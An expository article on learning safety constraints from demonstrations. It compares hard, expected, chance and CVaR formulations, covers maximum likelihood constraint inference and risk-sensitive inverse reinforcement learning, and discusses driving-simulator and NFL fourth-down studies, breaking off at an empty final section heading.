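# Learning constraints that hold with a chosen probability, risk level or confidence from demonstrations

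## What does it mean for a learned constraint to allow some violations?

Inverse constraint learning is the problem of inferring an unstated limit from the behaviour of someone who respects it, so that a robot or a self-driving car can respect it too. The learner is a computer program that already knows what the task rewards. It has recordings of a demonstrator (usually called an "expert" in papers), a person or another program that does the task well while staying within the limit. When researchers solve the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, they call it inverse constrained reinforcement learning, or ICRL.

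The first methods assumed that the demonstrator never breaks the limit. Real demonstrators sometimes do, for example when a gust of wind pushes a drone too close to a wall or another car brakes without warning. There are several ways to define a limit that allows such violations, and they differ in which behaviour counts as acceptable.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory τ is one complete run of states and actions. Solving the process means finding the policy with the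 highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, often makes later rewards count for less.

*Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) uses a delivery truck as an example. The truck can drive from its first warehouse to company A, B or C, for a reward of 5, 3 or 1 respectively. It then drives to a second warehouse, which costs 1 in fuel. The totals are 4, 2 and 0, so the best plan is to serve A.

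A constrained Markov decision process gives each state and action a cost c(s, a) in addition to its reward, and sets a budget b for the cumulative cost of a trajectory, G(τ) = Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ). In the truck example, the cost is the weight on board and the budget is 200 kg. The trips to A, B and C carry 300 kg, 200 kg and 100 kg. The trip to A exceeds the budget, so B becomes the best choice, even though it earns half as much as A.

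### A limit shows where reward goes uncollected

Suppose that an observer knows the rewards and the loads but not the weight limit, and sees the truck drive to B every day. The truck earns 2 when it could have earned 4 at A. If the driver is competent, something must rule out A, so the limit must be at least 200 kg and below 300 kg. The observer learns nothing about C, because a truck with no limit would also skip C, which has no reward.

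*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with an example. An agent gets more reward the faster it reaches a goal across a river, and the lower of two bridges is the quicker route. The demonstrator takes the upper bridge because, in the real world, a lion sits on the lower one. The simulator has no lion, so the detour is the only evidence of the danger, and a program trained in the simulator on reward alone takes the lower bridge.

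Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) start from the same idea in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They fit a model of how the system moves, then use it to generate trajectories that are close to the demonstrated ones but would have earned more reward. Because the demonstrator did not choose these trajectories, the method treats them as probable violations, so nobody has to collect unsafe data. The method also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard tool from optimisation theory, which assign each moment a multiplier that can be above zero only where the demonstrator is at the limit. Demonstrations that stay far inside the limit give little information about where it lies.

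All of this assumes that the reward is known. If both the reward and the constraint were unknown, many pairs of the two would fit the same demonstrations. Adding the limit to the reward as a penalty may not work either, because a penalty that explains the demonstrations can fail in a new task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two paths, a short one worth 10 that passes through a forbidden state and a longer one worth 9. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state reduces the short path's value to 8.5, which explains why the demonstrator takes the longer path. If the longer path is worth only 8 in a new task, an agent with the same penalty will go through the forbidden state, whereas a constraint would still keep it out.

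### The likelihood, and why learners prefer the smallest constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the intuition into statistics. They assume a demonstrator who is good but not perfect, so that trajectories become exponentially more likely as their reward rises. Trajectories that break the constraint have probability zero. For a set C of forbidden state-action pairs:

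P(τ | C) = exp(β R(τ)) × I(τ, C) / Z(C)

Here R(τ) is the total reward, and I(τ, C) is 1 if the trajectory avoids everything in C and 0 otherwise. The normaliser Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over all trajectories that C permits, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how skilled the demonstrator is. At zero the actions are random, and as β grows they approach perfect play. This is called the maximum entropy model, and in this form it applies to tasks where each action has only one possible outcome. For random outcomes, researchers use a version that works step by step.

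The probability of a set of recordings is the product of these terms. The rewards are fixed, so the learner can only change I and Z. A constraint that rules out even one recorded trajectory makes the product zero. Among the other constraints, the best has the smallest Z, meaning it forbids the most high-reward behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

In the truck example with β = 1, suppose all ten recorded trips go to B. With no constraint, one trip to B has probability e² / (e⁴ + e² + 1), about 0.12, and ten in a row have a probability of about 5 in 10 billion. Forbidding A raises the probability to 0.88 for one trip and 0.28 for all ten. Forbidding C as well raises both to 1. The likelihood is therefore highest when the truck may go only where it has already been seen to go, which is a useless answer.

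This is why learners look for the smallest constraint that explains the data. Scobee and Sastry start from an empty set and add whichever item raises the likelihood most. Other methods subtract a penalty for each forbidden item. Forbidding A raises the log-likelihood by about 20, and then forbidding C raises it by about 1.3, so any penalty between those values keeps the ban on A and drops the ban on C. The preference for small constraints is an assumption, though, because the truck might really have no access to C and the recordings would look the same.

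If one of the ten trips had gone to A, the likelihood of "A is forbidden" would be zero, however many trips avoided A. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it perfectly, and they leave constraints that are "generally respected" to future work.

### The forward step and the inverse step

Adding up all the trajectories is possible for a truck with three destinations but not for a walking robot, so Anwar and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no indicator with a neural network. The network outputs a feasibility φ between 0 and 1 for each state and action. A trajectory's feasibility is the product of φ over its steps, and the cost of each step is 1 − φ. Training alternates between two steps.

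The forward step uses ordinary constrained reinforcement learning to find the best policy under the current cost. The inverse step compares that policy's trajectories with the demonstrations, raising φ where the demonstrator goes and lowering it where only the policy goes. The update follows the average gradient of log φ(τ) over the demonstrations minus the same average over the policy's trajectories, so it stops when the two averages match. If the policy has found a shortcut that the demonstrator never takes, its cost rises and the next forward step has to find a different route.

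Anwar and colleagues want a hard constraint, which would mean a cost budget of zero. But the network never outputs exactly 1, so every trajectory has some cost and no policy could meet that budget. They instead limit the average cost to a very small number, which makes the constraint slightly lenient in practice.

The feasibilities of the individual steps are multiplied together, so a trajectory of 100 steps, each with a feasibility φ of 0.99, has an overall feasibility of only 0.37. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object that a single unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory's feasibility low, which makes the agent very cautious. They also object that a trajectory through steps with φ near 0.5 can still look attractive if the reward is high enough. So a feasibility between 0 and 1 softens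 the indicator, but it gives no control over how often the agent breaks the limit.

### Four ways to write the limit

To control that, the limit has to specify what happens when costs vary from run to run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, but four kinds are enough here. The example is ten trajectories with cumulative costs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 12, and a budget of 3.

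| Constraint | Condition on the cumulative cost G | The ten trajectories, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | P(G ≤ b) = 1 | Broken: one trajectory costs 12 |
| Expected | E[G] ≤ b | Met: the mean is 2 |
| Chance | P(G ≤ b) ≥ δ | Met at δ = 0.9, broken at δ = 0.95 |
| CVaR | CVaR(G, α) ≤ b | Broken at α = 0.2: the value is 7.5 |

A hard constraint must hold for every trajectory. An expected constraint limits the average cost, so low-cost trajectories can offset high-cost ones. A chance constraint requires at least a fraction δ of trajectories, called the satisfaction level, to stay within budget, so it tolerates a violation rate of up to 1 − δ. Nine of the ten trajectories cost 3 or less, so a budget of 3 satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.9.

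CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. It is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. The worst fifth of the ten is the pair 3 and 12, and their average is 7.5. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, compute it with a formula that is easier to optimise. With α as the worst share, it reads:

CVaR(G, α) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(G − ν, 0)] / α }

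At ν = 3 only the last trajectory exceeds ν, by 9, so the expected excess is 0.9, and 3 + 0.9 / 0.2 is again 7.5. With α = 1, CVaR is the mean, which gives the expected constraint. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome, which gives the hard constraint. In the example, CVaR is within the budget of 3 when α is at least two thirds.

If the last cost rises from 12 to 1,200, the chance constraint at 0.9 still holds because nine runs in ten are within budget, but the mean jumps to 120.8. If instead six runs cost 4 and four cost nothing, the mean is 2.4 and the expected constraint holds, yet the agent goes over budget in six of the ten runs. The right form depends on what a violation does. Chow and colleagues point out that a limit on probability suits cases with a clear failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. They prefer CVaR where the size of the loss matters,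 as in finance.

Chance constraints can also apply to states. Wachi and colleagues cap the probability that a run enters any unsafe state, and another variant caps the probability that a single action leads into a bad state. The cap on a whole run is hard to handle directly, so a common substitute is to cap the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that a suitable constraint on average cumulative cost guarantees the chance constraint if there is no discounting, and nearly guarantees it if γ is close to 1. However, the substitute can rule out policies that meet the chance constraint. If one run in twenty enters an unsafe state and stays there for ten steps, the probability is 0.05 but the expected count is 0.5, so the policy meets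 a cap of 0.05 on the probability but not on the count.

CVaR can also replace a chance constraint, as in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026). If the average cost of the worst tenth of runs is within budget, then at least nine runs in ten are within budget. The CVaR constraint is again stricter than the constraint it replaces. In the ten-trajectory example, the worst tenth is the run with a cost of 12, so the CVaR constraint at α = 0.1 fails even though the chance constraint at δ = 0.9 holds.

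Under a hard constraint, a single demonstration with a cost of 12 proves that the budget is at least 12. Under the other three constraints it proves very little, because they apply to the distribution of a policy's outcomes and no single trajectory can violate them. The learner has to judge the demonstrations as a group, and there may be only a few of them.

### How often the demonstrator slips, and how sure the learner is

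Ten demonstrations are too few to determine with any certainty what violation rate a demonstrator tolerates. If nine of the ten stay within budget, the obvious estimate is one in ten. However, a demonstrator who goes over budget 20% of the time would produce exactly nine within-budget runs in ten with probability 0.27, and one who goes over only 1% of the time would do so with probability 0.09.

The violation rate and the learner's doubt are separate quantities. The violation rate comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, such as wind, slippery roads and what other drivers do. More data helps the learner measure this randomness but does not reduce it. The learner's doubt is epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance due to limited data, so it shrinks as data is added.

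How often a driver violates a constraint is separate from how much the learner knows about it. Suppose driver A aims to leave a two-second gap when changing lanes on a motorway, but traffic is unpredictable and the gap ends up shorter in one merge out of twenty. After seeing 40,000 of A's merges, the learner knows the gap and the 5% violation rate very precisely, and another 40,000 merges would leave the rate at 5%. Driver B never leaves less than two seconds, but the learner has seen only eight of B's merges, all on dry afternoons. It can conclude almost nothing from this perfect record, since a driver with A's habits would also produce eight clean merges in a row about two times in three.

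The remedies also differ. Someone who finds A's habits too loose should set a higher δ when training the new car. Someone worried about B should collect more merges or, if that is impossible, set the learner to favor stricter constraints.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which the user chooses a confidence level λ, say 90%. The method aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with at least that probability. With few demonstrations, the constraint is very restrictive. As demonstrations accumulate, the same λ permits a looser one. This approach is in tension with the preference for the smallest constraint, which keeps the learner from banning harmless behaviour but often permits too much when it is wrong.

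Subramanian and colleagues also use a lane change as their example, but they define feasibility as the fraction of people who would judge a given trajectory safe. As in the earlier example, the learner is uncertain about a real-world proportion, and they represent that uncertainty with a probability distribution. However, disagreement among judges is different from one driver's rate of slips, so we can't directly infer how often the demonstrator goes over a budget from the fact that 70% of people call a trajectory safe.

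### One vocabulary for several quantities

The literature often uses the same term for different kinds of allowed violation, and "soft" is the least consistently used. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) defines a soft constraint as a limit on average cumulative cost, and leaves constraints that hold with a given probability to future work. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses the term for learned costs that an agent can trade off against reward.

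"Risk" also has several meanings. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "risk-level" for the tail fraction of CVaR. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, the "risk parameter" is the tolerated violation rate. Subramanian and colleagues write that people can choose constraints to suit their "risk profiles", and what people choose there is λ, the learner's confidence.

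"Confidence" causes the most trouble, because it sounds like a claim about knowledge. Gaurav describes a budget that holds with "confidence at least δ", where δ is a share of trajectories. Chow and colleagues use "confidence level" in two problems, and a higher level is more cautious in one but less cautious in the other. In their CVaR problem, a level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of outcomes. In their chance-constrained problem, the level is the probability of violation, so a cautious user would pick 0.05. A constraint "at 90% confidence" could thus mean that nine runs in ten stay within budget, or that the learner is 90% sure its limit is strict enough, depending on how the paper defines the term.

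The symbols clash too. The second column below gives the usage from here on.

| Quantity | Symbol | In other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on cumulative cost | b | β in Gaurav; ε in Liu and colleagues; α in Anwar and colleagues; β or α, depending on the problem, in Chow and colleagues |
| Satisfaction level | δ | δ in Gaurav; in Anwar and colleagues δ is the weight of the charge for large constraints |
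| Tolerated violation rate | 1 − δ | δ in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*; β in Chow and colleagues; ξ in Wachi and colleagues |
| Tail fraction of CVaR | α | 1 − α in the formula of Chow and colleagues |
| Learner's confidence | λ | ξ in Liu and colleagues, where λ is a multiplier that prices the cost against the reward |
| Feasibility | φ | ζ in Anwar and colleagues |

The easiest difference to miss is that papers define δ in opposite ways. Setting δ = 0.05 allows violations up to 5% of the time in one paper and up to 95% of the time in another.

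## How can a demonstrator's tolerance for risk be read from its choices?

Counting violations is a slow way to learn how much risk a demonstrator accepts, because a short record may contain none. The demonstrator's choices are more informative, as long as the observer knows how likely each action is to violate the constraint. A driver who overtakes when there is a 3% chance of a collision has accepted a 3% risk, whether or not a collision follows.

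Some researchers infer a cap on the risk that the demonstrator will take in any single action, which makes the tolerance part of a constraint. Others infer the demonstrator's general attitude to gambles, such as how heavily it weighs a rare crash against a small delay, without assuming that it obeys any limit.

### A cap on the risk of each action

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method of Scobee and Sastry to tasks with random outcomes. They replaced the rule "never enter state x" with a cap on the chance of entering it:

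P(next state = x | current state, action) ≤ ψ(x)

The one-step threshold ψ(x) is the highest allowed probability that a single action leads to the bad state x. A threshold of 0 forbids every action that could lead directly to x, and a threshold of 1 removes the constraint. Suppose gusts sometimes push a drone into a wall. With ψ = 0.05, the drone may make a move with a 4% chance of hitting the wall but not one with a 6% chance.

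The cap ψ limits the risk of each action, but the risk of a whole trajectory also depends on how many risky actions it contains. If the drone makes ten moves that each carry a 4% risk of hitting the wall, it has a 34% chance of hitting it at least once, compared with 4% if it makes only one such move. Both trajectories satisfy the same ψ, so ψ is a different quantity from the tolerated violation rate 1 − δ, which applies to whole trajectories.

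### Separating choice from luck

Scobee and Sastry's likelihood suits tasks in which each action has one possible outcome, because the demonstrator's actions then determine the trajectory. When outcomes are random, the trajectory also depends on chance.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a safe action that earns 1 and a gamble that earns 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so a sensible demonstrator would usually play safe. If we weight each trajectory by its probability times the exponential of its reward, the winning gamble gets 0.1 × e⁵, or 14.8, the losing gamble gets 0.9, and the safe action gets 2.7. The model then predicts that the demonstrator gambles 85% of the time and wins 94% of those gambles. This is wrong because the demonstrator can choose whether to gamble but can't change the 10% chance of winning.

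McPherson and colleagues therefore use maximum causal entropy, a principle that Brian Ziebart developed in 2010. Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is. The principle selects the least predictable policy that fits what we know about the demonstrator, and each decision may depend only on what has already happened. The result is a pair of equations that a computer solves backwards from the last step:

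Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[V(x′)]

V(x) = log Σ exp Q(x, a), summed over the legal actions

Here x′ is the random next state, Q is the value of taking action a in state x, and V is the value of x. The probability of a legal action is exp(Q(x, a) − V(x)), and illegal actions have probability zero. The recursion for Q and V is called the soft Bellman recursion because it replaces the maximum in the standard Bellman equation of reinforcement learning with a smoothed version. In the example, Q is 0.5 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action, so the demonstrator gambles 38% of the time. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the method reduces to ordinary maximum entropy if nothing in the environment is random.

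### Scoring every candidate in one pass

The learner has to compare many candidate constraints, and solving the recursion again for each of them would be expensive. McPherson and colleagues avoid this with a ratio:

F(x) = exp(V_new(x)) / exp(V_old(x))

V_old is the value of x under the constraints accepted so far, and V_new is its value after adding one candidate. If the candidate permits the demonstrations, adding it multiplies their likelihood by 1/F, with F evaluated at the starting state. The best such candidate is therefore the one with the lowest F. In the example, forbidding the gamble gives an F of 0.62 and raises the probability of the safe choice from 0.62 to 1.

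The ratio has its own backward recursion:

F(x) = Σ P_old(a | x) × exp(E[log F(x′)]), summed over the actions that the candidate permits

It starts at 1 after the last step and uses only probabilities the learner has already computed for the old constraints, so one backward pass can score all the candidates. Computation grows with problem size at the same rate as in the version without randomness. The learner then adds the best candidate and repeats, as in Scobee and Sastry's method.

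When each action has only one possible outcome, F is the probability that a demonstrator who ignored the candidate constraint would have obeyed it anyway. A constraint that such a demonstrator would have broken almost every time, but the real one never broke, gets a low F and a high score. When outcomes are random, the formula takes a geometric average over the possible next states, so F is no longer exactly a probability. Applying the formula to recordings is also slightly approximate. The factor 1/F is exact for a plan, but a recorded run followed one particular sequence of random outcomes, so its change in log-likelihood matches −log F only on average.

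### Why the strictest threshold wins

Lowering ψ(x) can make actions illegal but never legal, so it can lower F but never raise it. The learner should therefore always pick the lowest threshold that still permits everything in the recordings. The same preference for strictness made "go only to B" the most likely constraint in the truck example, but here it applies to a numerical threshold.

The resulting rule sets ψ(x), for each state x, to the highest probability with which any recorded action would lead to x. In every state from which x is reachable, some action has the smallest chance of entering x, and ψ(x) must be at least the largest of these minimum risks. If it were lower, at least one state would have no legal action, and any run that reached that state would break the constraint.

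The rule estimates the demonstrator's risk tolerance from the risks it took, not from the outcomes. If a drone makes a move with a 4% risk of hitting the wall, the estimate is 4% whether the drone gets through or a gust blows it into the wall. This is an advantage over counting crashes, but it requires knowing the probabilities. If the observer believes that a move carried a 4% risk when it actually carried 15%, the estimate will be wrong by the same amount.

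Suppose the drone's real limit is 10% and the available routes carry risks of 1%, 4% and 20% per move. A drone that never exceeds its limit will use only the 1% and 4% routes, so the estimate is 4%, the highest risk it takes. The estimate can't exceed the true limit as long as the demonstrator always has an action within that limit and never chooses one above it. How far the estimate falls below the true limit depends on the options the task offered. Another thousand recordings on the same routes would still give 4%, whereas one recording on a route with a 9% risk would raise the estimate to 9%.

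A demonstrator that sometimes makes mistakes causes the opposite error. The estimate is a maximum, so a single careless action sets it. If the drone takes the 20% route by mistake once in every thousand moves, ten recordings of 20 moves each have an 18% chance of including such a mistake, and a hundred recordings have an 86% chance. More data therefore makes the estimate more likely to be 20%, twice the real limit. Scobee and Sastry's method has the same weakness, and putting a probability in the constraint doesn't remove it, because the model still assumes the demonstrator has exactly zero probability of choosing a forbidden action.

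### What the gridworld test measured

McPherson and colleagues tested their algorithm on a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves. The agent produced 100 demonstrations while trying, imperfectly, to reach a goal by a short path. It could move in eight directions, and each move had a 0.1 chance of going in one of the other seven directions at random instead. They fixed every threshold at ψ = 0.25, for both the true constraints and the candidates.

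According to the paper's text, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by its fifth iteration. According to the caption of the results figure, the first few constraints raised the likelihood a great deal, and the gain dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was correct, but for the sixth the algorithm missed the real constraints outside the area that the demonstrations covered and wrongly chose one on the boundary of that area. Since the gain was already small by the fifth constraint, it would be hard to choose a stopping point that keeps the fifth and rejects the sixth.

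The test shows that the algorithm can find where the hazards are, but not that it can find how much risk the demonstrator accepts. An agent that aims at a hazard enters it with probability 0.9. An agent that passes beside it enters only by slipping in the wrong direction, with probability 0.1 / 7, or about 0.014. Away from the edges of the board, these are the only two possible risks from a neighbouring cell. Thresholds of 0.02, 0.25 and 0.8 therefore permit the same actions, and demonstrators with these tolerances would behave identically.

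The experiment also did not test the threshold rule, because the thresholds were fixed in advance. In the open part of this board, the rule could only have returned 0.014, the floor, or 0.9. It could not have returned 0.25, although 0.014 would have produced the right behaviour there. Testing whether the method can recover a tolerance would require several demonstrators with different limits and a board with graded risks, for example one where the chance of slipping varies from cell to cell.

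### What a choice between gambles reveals

McPherson and colleagues suggest that models of risk-sensitive decision-making might describe human experts better. Such models already existed in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from what it does, though most work in that field assumes that the agent cares only about the average outcome. In 2017, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* and tried to infer how the agent weighs uncertain outcomes.

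They assume that the agent uses a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. The mean is one example and CVaR is another. They consider only coherent risk measures, which satisfy four conditions:

- A cost that is never higher than another, whatever happens, is never riskier.
- Adding a fixed amount to a cost adds the same amount to its risk.
- Multiplying a cost by a positive number multiplies its risk by that number.
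- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

A theorem from 1999 by Philippe Artzner and colleagues gives these measures a simple form. Every coherent risk measure is the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions:

ρ(Z) = max over q in 𝒫 of E_q[Z]

The set 𝒫 is the risk envelope. The agent is risk-neutral and cares about the mean if 𝒫 contains only the true probabilities, and it always prepares for the worst if 𝒫 contains every possible distribution. For CVaR with tail fraction α, 𝒫 contains the distributions that give no outcome more than 1/α times its true probability. Finding the agent's attitude to risk therefore means finding 𝒫.

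A driver is following a car that might brake. The penalty for staying close is 0 if the car keeps going and 10 if it brakes, while the penalty for dropping back is 2 in either case. The risk of staying close is 10 times the highest braking probability in the driver's envelope. If the driver drops back, that probability must be at least 0.2. If heavier traffic then raises the penalty for dropping back to 4 and the driver stays close, the probability is at most 0.4, so the two choices together place it between 0.2 and 0.4.

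If the car brakes 10% of the time, the driver acts as though braking were two to four times as likely. For a driver who uses CVaR, this means a tail fraction α between a quarter and a half. More choices at prices between 2 and 4 would narrow the range.

Real drivers choose from a continuous range of actions, so a single choice can give a sharper bound. Suppose the driver picks a gap u between 0 and 1. The cost is u² if the car ahead keeps going, because a long gap is a nuisance, and (1 − u)² if it brakes, because a short gap is dangerous. If the driver puts the chance of braking at q, the average cost is lowest at u = q. A driver who keeps a gap of 0.3 has therefore made the best choice for a braking probability of 0.3, with an average cost of 0.21. If the envelope contained a higher probability, the driver would have kept a longer gap, so we can discard every probability above 0.3. We learn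 nothing about the lower ones, because a driver whose envelope runs from 0 to 0.3 keeps the same gap as one whose envelope contains only 0.3.

Majumdar and colleagues do this for any finite number of outcomes. Their algorithm starts with the largest possible envelope, which belongs to an agent that always prepares for the worst. For each demonstration, it solves a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, to find the highest average cost compatible with the demonstrated action being optimal. It then removes every distribution with a higher average cost. If every demonstration is optimal, the remaining set always contains the true envelope. The estimate is too cautious at first and becomes less so with more data, whereas McPherson's estimate becomes looser only when the demonstrator accepts a higher risk than before.

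Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, added a proof that the algorithm's predicted actions match the demonstrator's throughout a region of states if the demonstrations eventually cover the whole region. The proof requires the costs to be strictly convex in the action, among other conditions. The estimated envelope may still differ from the true one, though in a simulated example with three random outcomes, about 20 demonstrated states brought the two close together.

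### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Majumdar and colleagues tried their method on ten people who played a simple driving game with a joystick. They had to follow another car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the game set the lead car's speed at random to one of five settings. The lead car kept its normal speed 65% of the time and slowed by 7.5 metres per second 2.5% of the time. The participants knew the five settings and saw a countdown to the next change, but nobody told them the probabilities. The researchers trained the model on one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute.

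Some people dropped back just before each change and then closed the gap again, while others stayed close the whole time. The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral model, which minimises average cost, for eight of the ten participants, and cut the error by about 30% in the best case. But for participant 9, its error was about twice that of the risk-neutral model, at 11.6 against 5.6. This person's envelope still covered almost every possible distribution, so the model predicted the behaviour of a driver who prepares for the worst. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that a minute of data may have been too little for that participant.

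They also warn that the algorithm can't restore a distribution after removing it, so it will still classify a driver who is cautious at first and risk-neutral later as cautious. As with the threshold rule of McPherson and colleagues, a few actions can permanently fix the estimate.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment in a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Each of the ten participants had about a minute to get used to the simulator, then provided a minute of training data and a minute of test data. As before, they did not know the probabilities.

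This time the model assumed that drivers plan two of the leader's manoeuvres ahead. The exact method is impractical here because it requires knowing what the driver would have done after manoeuvres that never happened. Singh and colleagues instead used maximum likelihood, with a softened recursion like the one above, to fit the envelope along with weights for factors such as distance, speed difference and jerky acceleration. This allows for imperfect driving, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to contain the true envelope.

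The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than the risk-neutral one for all ten participants, by 2.6% to 22% and by about 11% on average. It predicted relative speed better for nine of the ten, by up to 23%. The gains were largest for the most cautious drivers. The gain was 22% for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader, while the two models did about equally well for participant 4, who stayed about three car lengths behind. When participant 2 got unusually close to the leader, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the gap would shrink further.

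It is less clear that these gains measure attitude to risk. Participant 2's envelope covered probabilities of roughly 0.5 to 0.85 that the leader would brake, but the true probability was 0.3. The envelope of someone who uses CVaR and knows the odds would include 0.3, so no value of α describes this driver. A simpler explanation is that the participant overestimated how often the leader braked, which would be understandable after driving for only a few minutes without being told the odds. A risk-neutral driver with that belief would also hang back.

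Singh and colleagues want to capture both caution about known risks and uncertainty about the odds, which coherent risk measures combine. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict driving. However, their risk-neutral baseline had to use the true probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from modeling caution and how much from fitting the driver's beliefs. A risk-neutral model with fitted probabilities, or participants who knew the odds, would have separated the two.

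### Football coaches and other noisy demonstrators

The same problem arises with real decisions. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies coaches in the National Football League, the main professional American football league. A team has four attempts to advance ten yards. Before the fourth, the coach can choose to kick or to try for the remaining distance, and the team loses the ball if the try fails. Coaches choose to try less often than statistical models recommend.

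Sandholtz and colleagues assume that each football coach maximises a quantile of the future value of the game rather than its average. A coach who maximises the 0.2 quantile chooses the play with the best result that he can count on at least four times in five. On fourth down at the 38-yard line with four yards to go, low quantiles favour a punt, which gives up the ball far from the team's own goal. Higher quantiles favour a field goal, and the highest favour going for it. Using play-by-play data from 2014 to 2022, the researchers looked for the quantile that made the coaches' decisions closest to optimal. They found that coaches maximise low quantiles, accept more risk in the opponent's half and have become bolder over the years.

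The estimates depend on the researchers' model of the game, which leaves out the score and the time remaining to keep the problem manageable. Sandholtz and colleagues partly compensate by separately analysing situations with different chances of winning. They also cite earlier work showing that errors in the data make models recommend too much risk. The official records, for example, list both two inches to go and 71 inches to go as one yard. If a model exaggerates the chance of success, a coach who judges it more accurately will look timid.

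A person's tolerance may also change during a task. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, describe a choice between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble if they have already earned €1,000 and the certain €50 if they have earned nothing. They asked 15 members of their lab to choose actions in a small five-step task with money-like rewards, and ten made choices that depended on their earnings so far. A threshold ψ(x) that depends only on the state can't represent this unless the state includes the earnings.

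Lazzati and Metelli represent a person's attitude to risk with a utility function, which gives the value of each total reward to that person. A concave function produces caution and a convex one a taste for risk. They prove that the function's shape makes no difference when nothing in the environment is random, so it can't be inferred from demonstrations there. In a random environment, many utility functions can still fit the same behaviour, but Lazzati and Metelli show that demonstrations from enough different environments would identify a single one.

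Several methods fix the form of the risk attitude in advance. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a value function based on prospect theory, a psychological model of how people judge gains and losses, and fits its parameters step by step. Singh and colleagues estimate the envelope directly because, they argue, the right form is hard to know beforehand. Other work treats the risk level only as an input. In the main experiments of *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Zhao and Wu set CVaR to the worst 5% of outcomes and learn the distribution of rewards. Their method produces a cautious policy but doesn't estimate how cautious the demonstrator was.

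The most direct way to handle careless actions is to assume that the demonstrator can make mistakes about risk as well as reward. If a drone had 200 opportunities to take a quicker route with a 20% risk and took it once, the threshold rule gives ψ = 0.2. But if the drone's limit is below 20% and it slips 1% of the time, the probability that it slips on that occasion and no other is about 0.001. If its limit is 20%, the quicker route is allowed, and a drone that wants to save time should take it at least half the time, so the probability of the record is below 10⁻⁵⁹. The evidence overwhelmingly favours the stricter limit.

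*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses a Bayesian method to infer an agent's attitude to risk from its decisions. The method assigns a probability to each possible risk objective in a broad family that includes CVaR, and updates these probabilities as the agent acts, allowing for random and suboptimal actions. It then trains a new policy to optimise the inferred objective. The method does not infer a limit that the agent refuses to cross.

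### A price and a limit

That difference affects how we can use the estimate. The driver in the earlier example dropped back when the penalty for doing so was 2 and stayed close when it was 4. A driver who trades risk against delay in this way will accept almost any chance of a crash if the penalty for delay is large enough. A driver with a constraint of ψ = 0.05 will not take a 6% risk, however much time it would save.

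If the penalty for delay is always 2, a driver who weighs risk against delay and one who keeps risk below a fixed limit may behave identically, and a learner could fit either model to the recordings. The models differ when the stakes change. In an ambulance, for example, where every minute matters more, a copy of the first driver will take more risks, while a copy of the second will take no more than the original did. An estimated envelope or quantile also doesn't by itself give a violation rate. We can simulate the modelled driver on a given road and count how often it gets too close, but the count applies only to that road and those stakes, and it will change on another road even though the driver's attitude to risk stays the same.

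## How is a limit on the probability of going over a cost budget learned?

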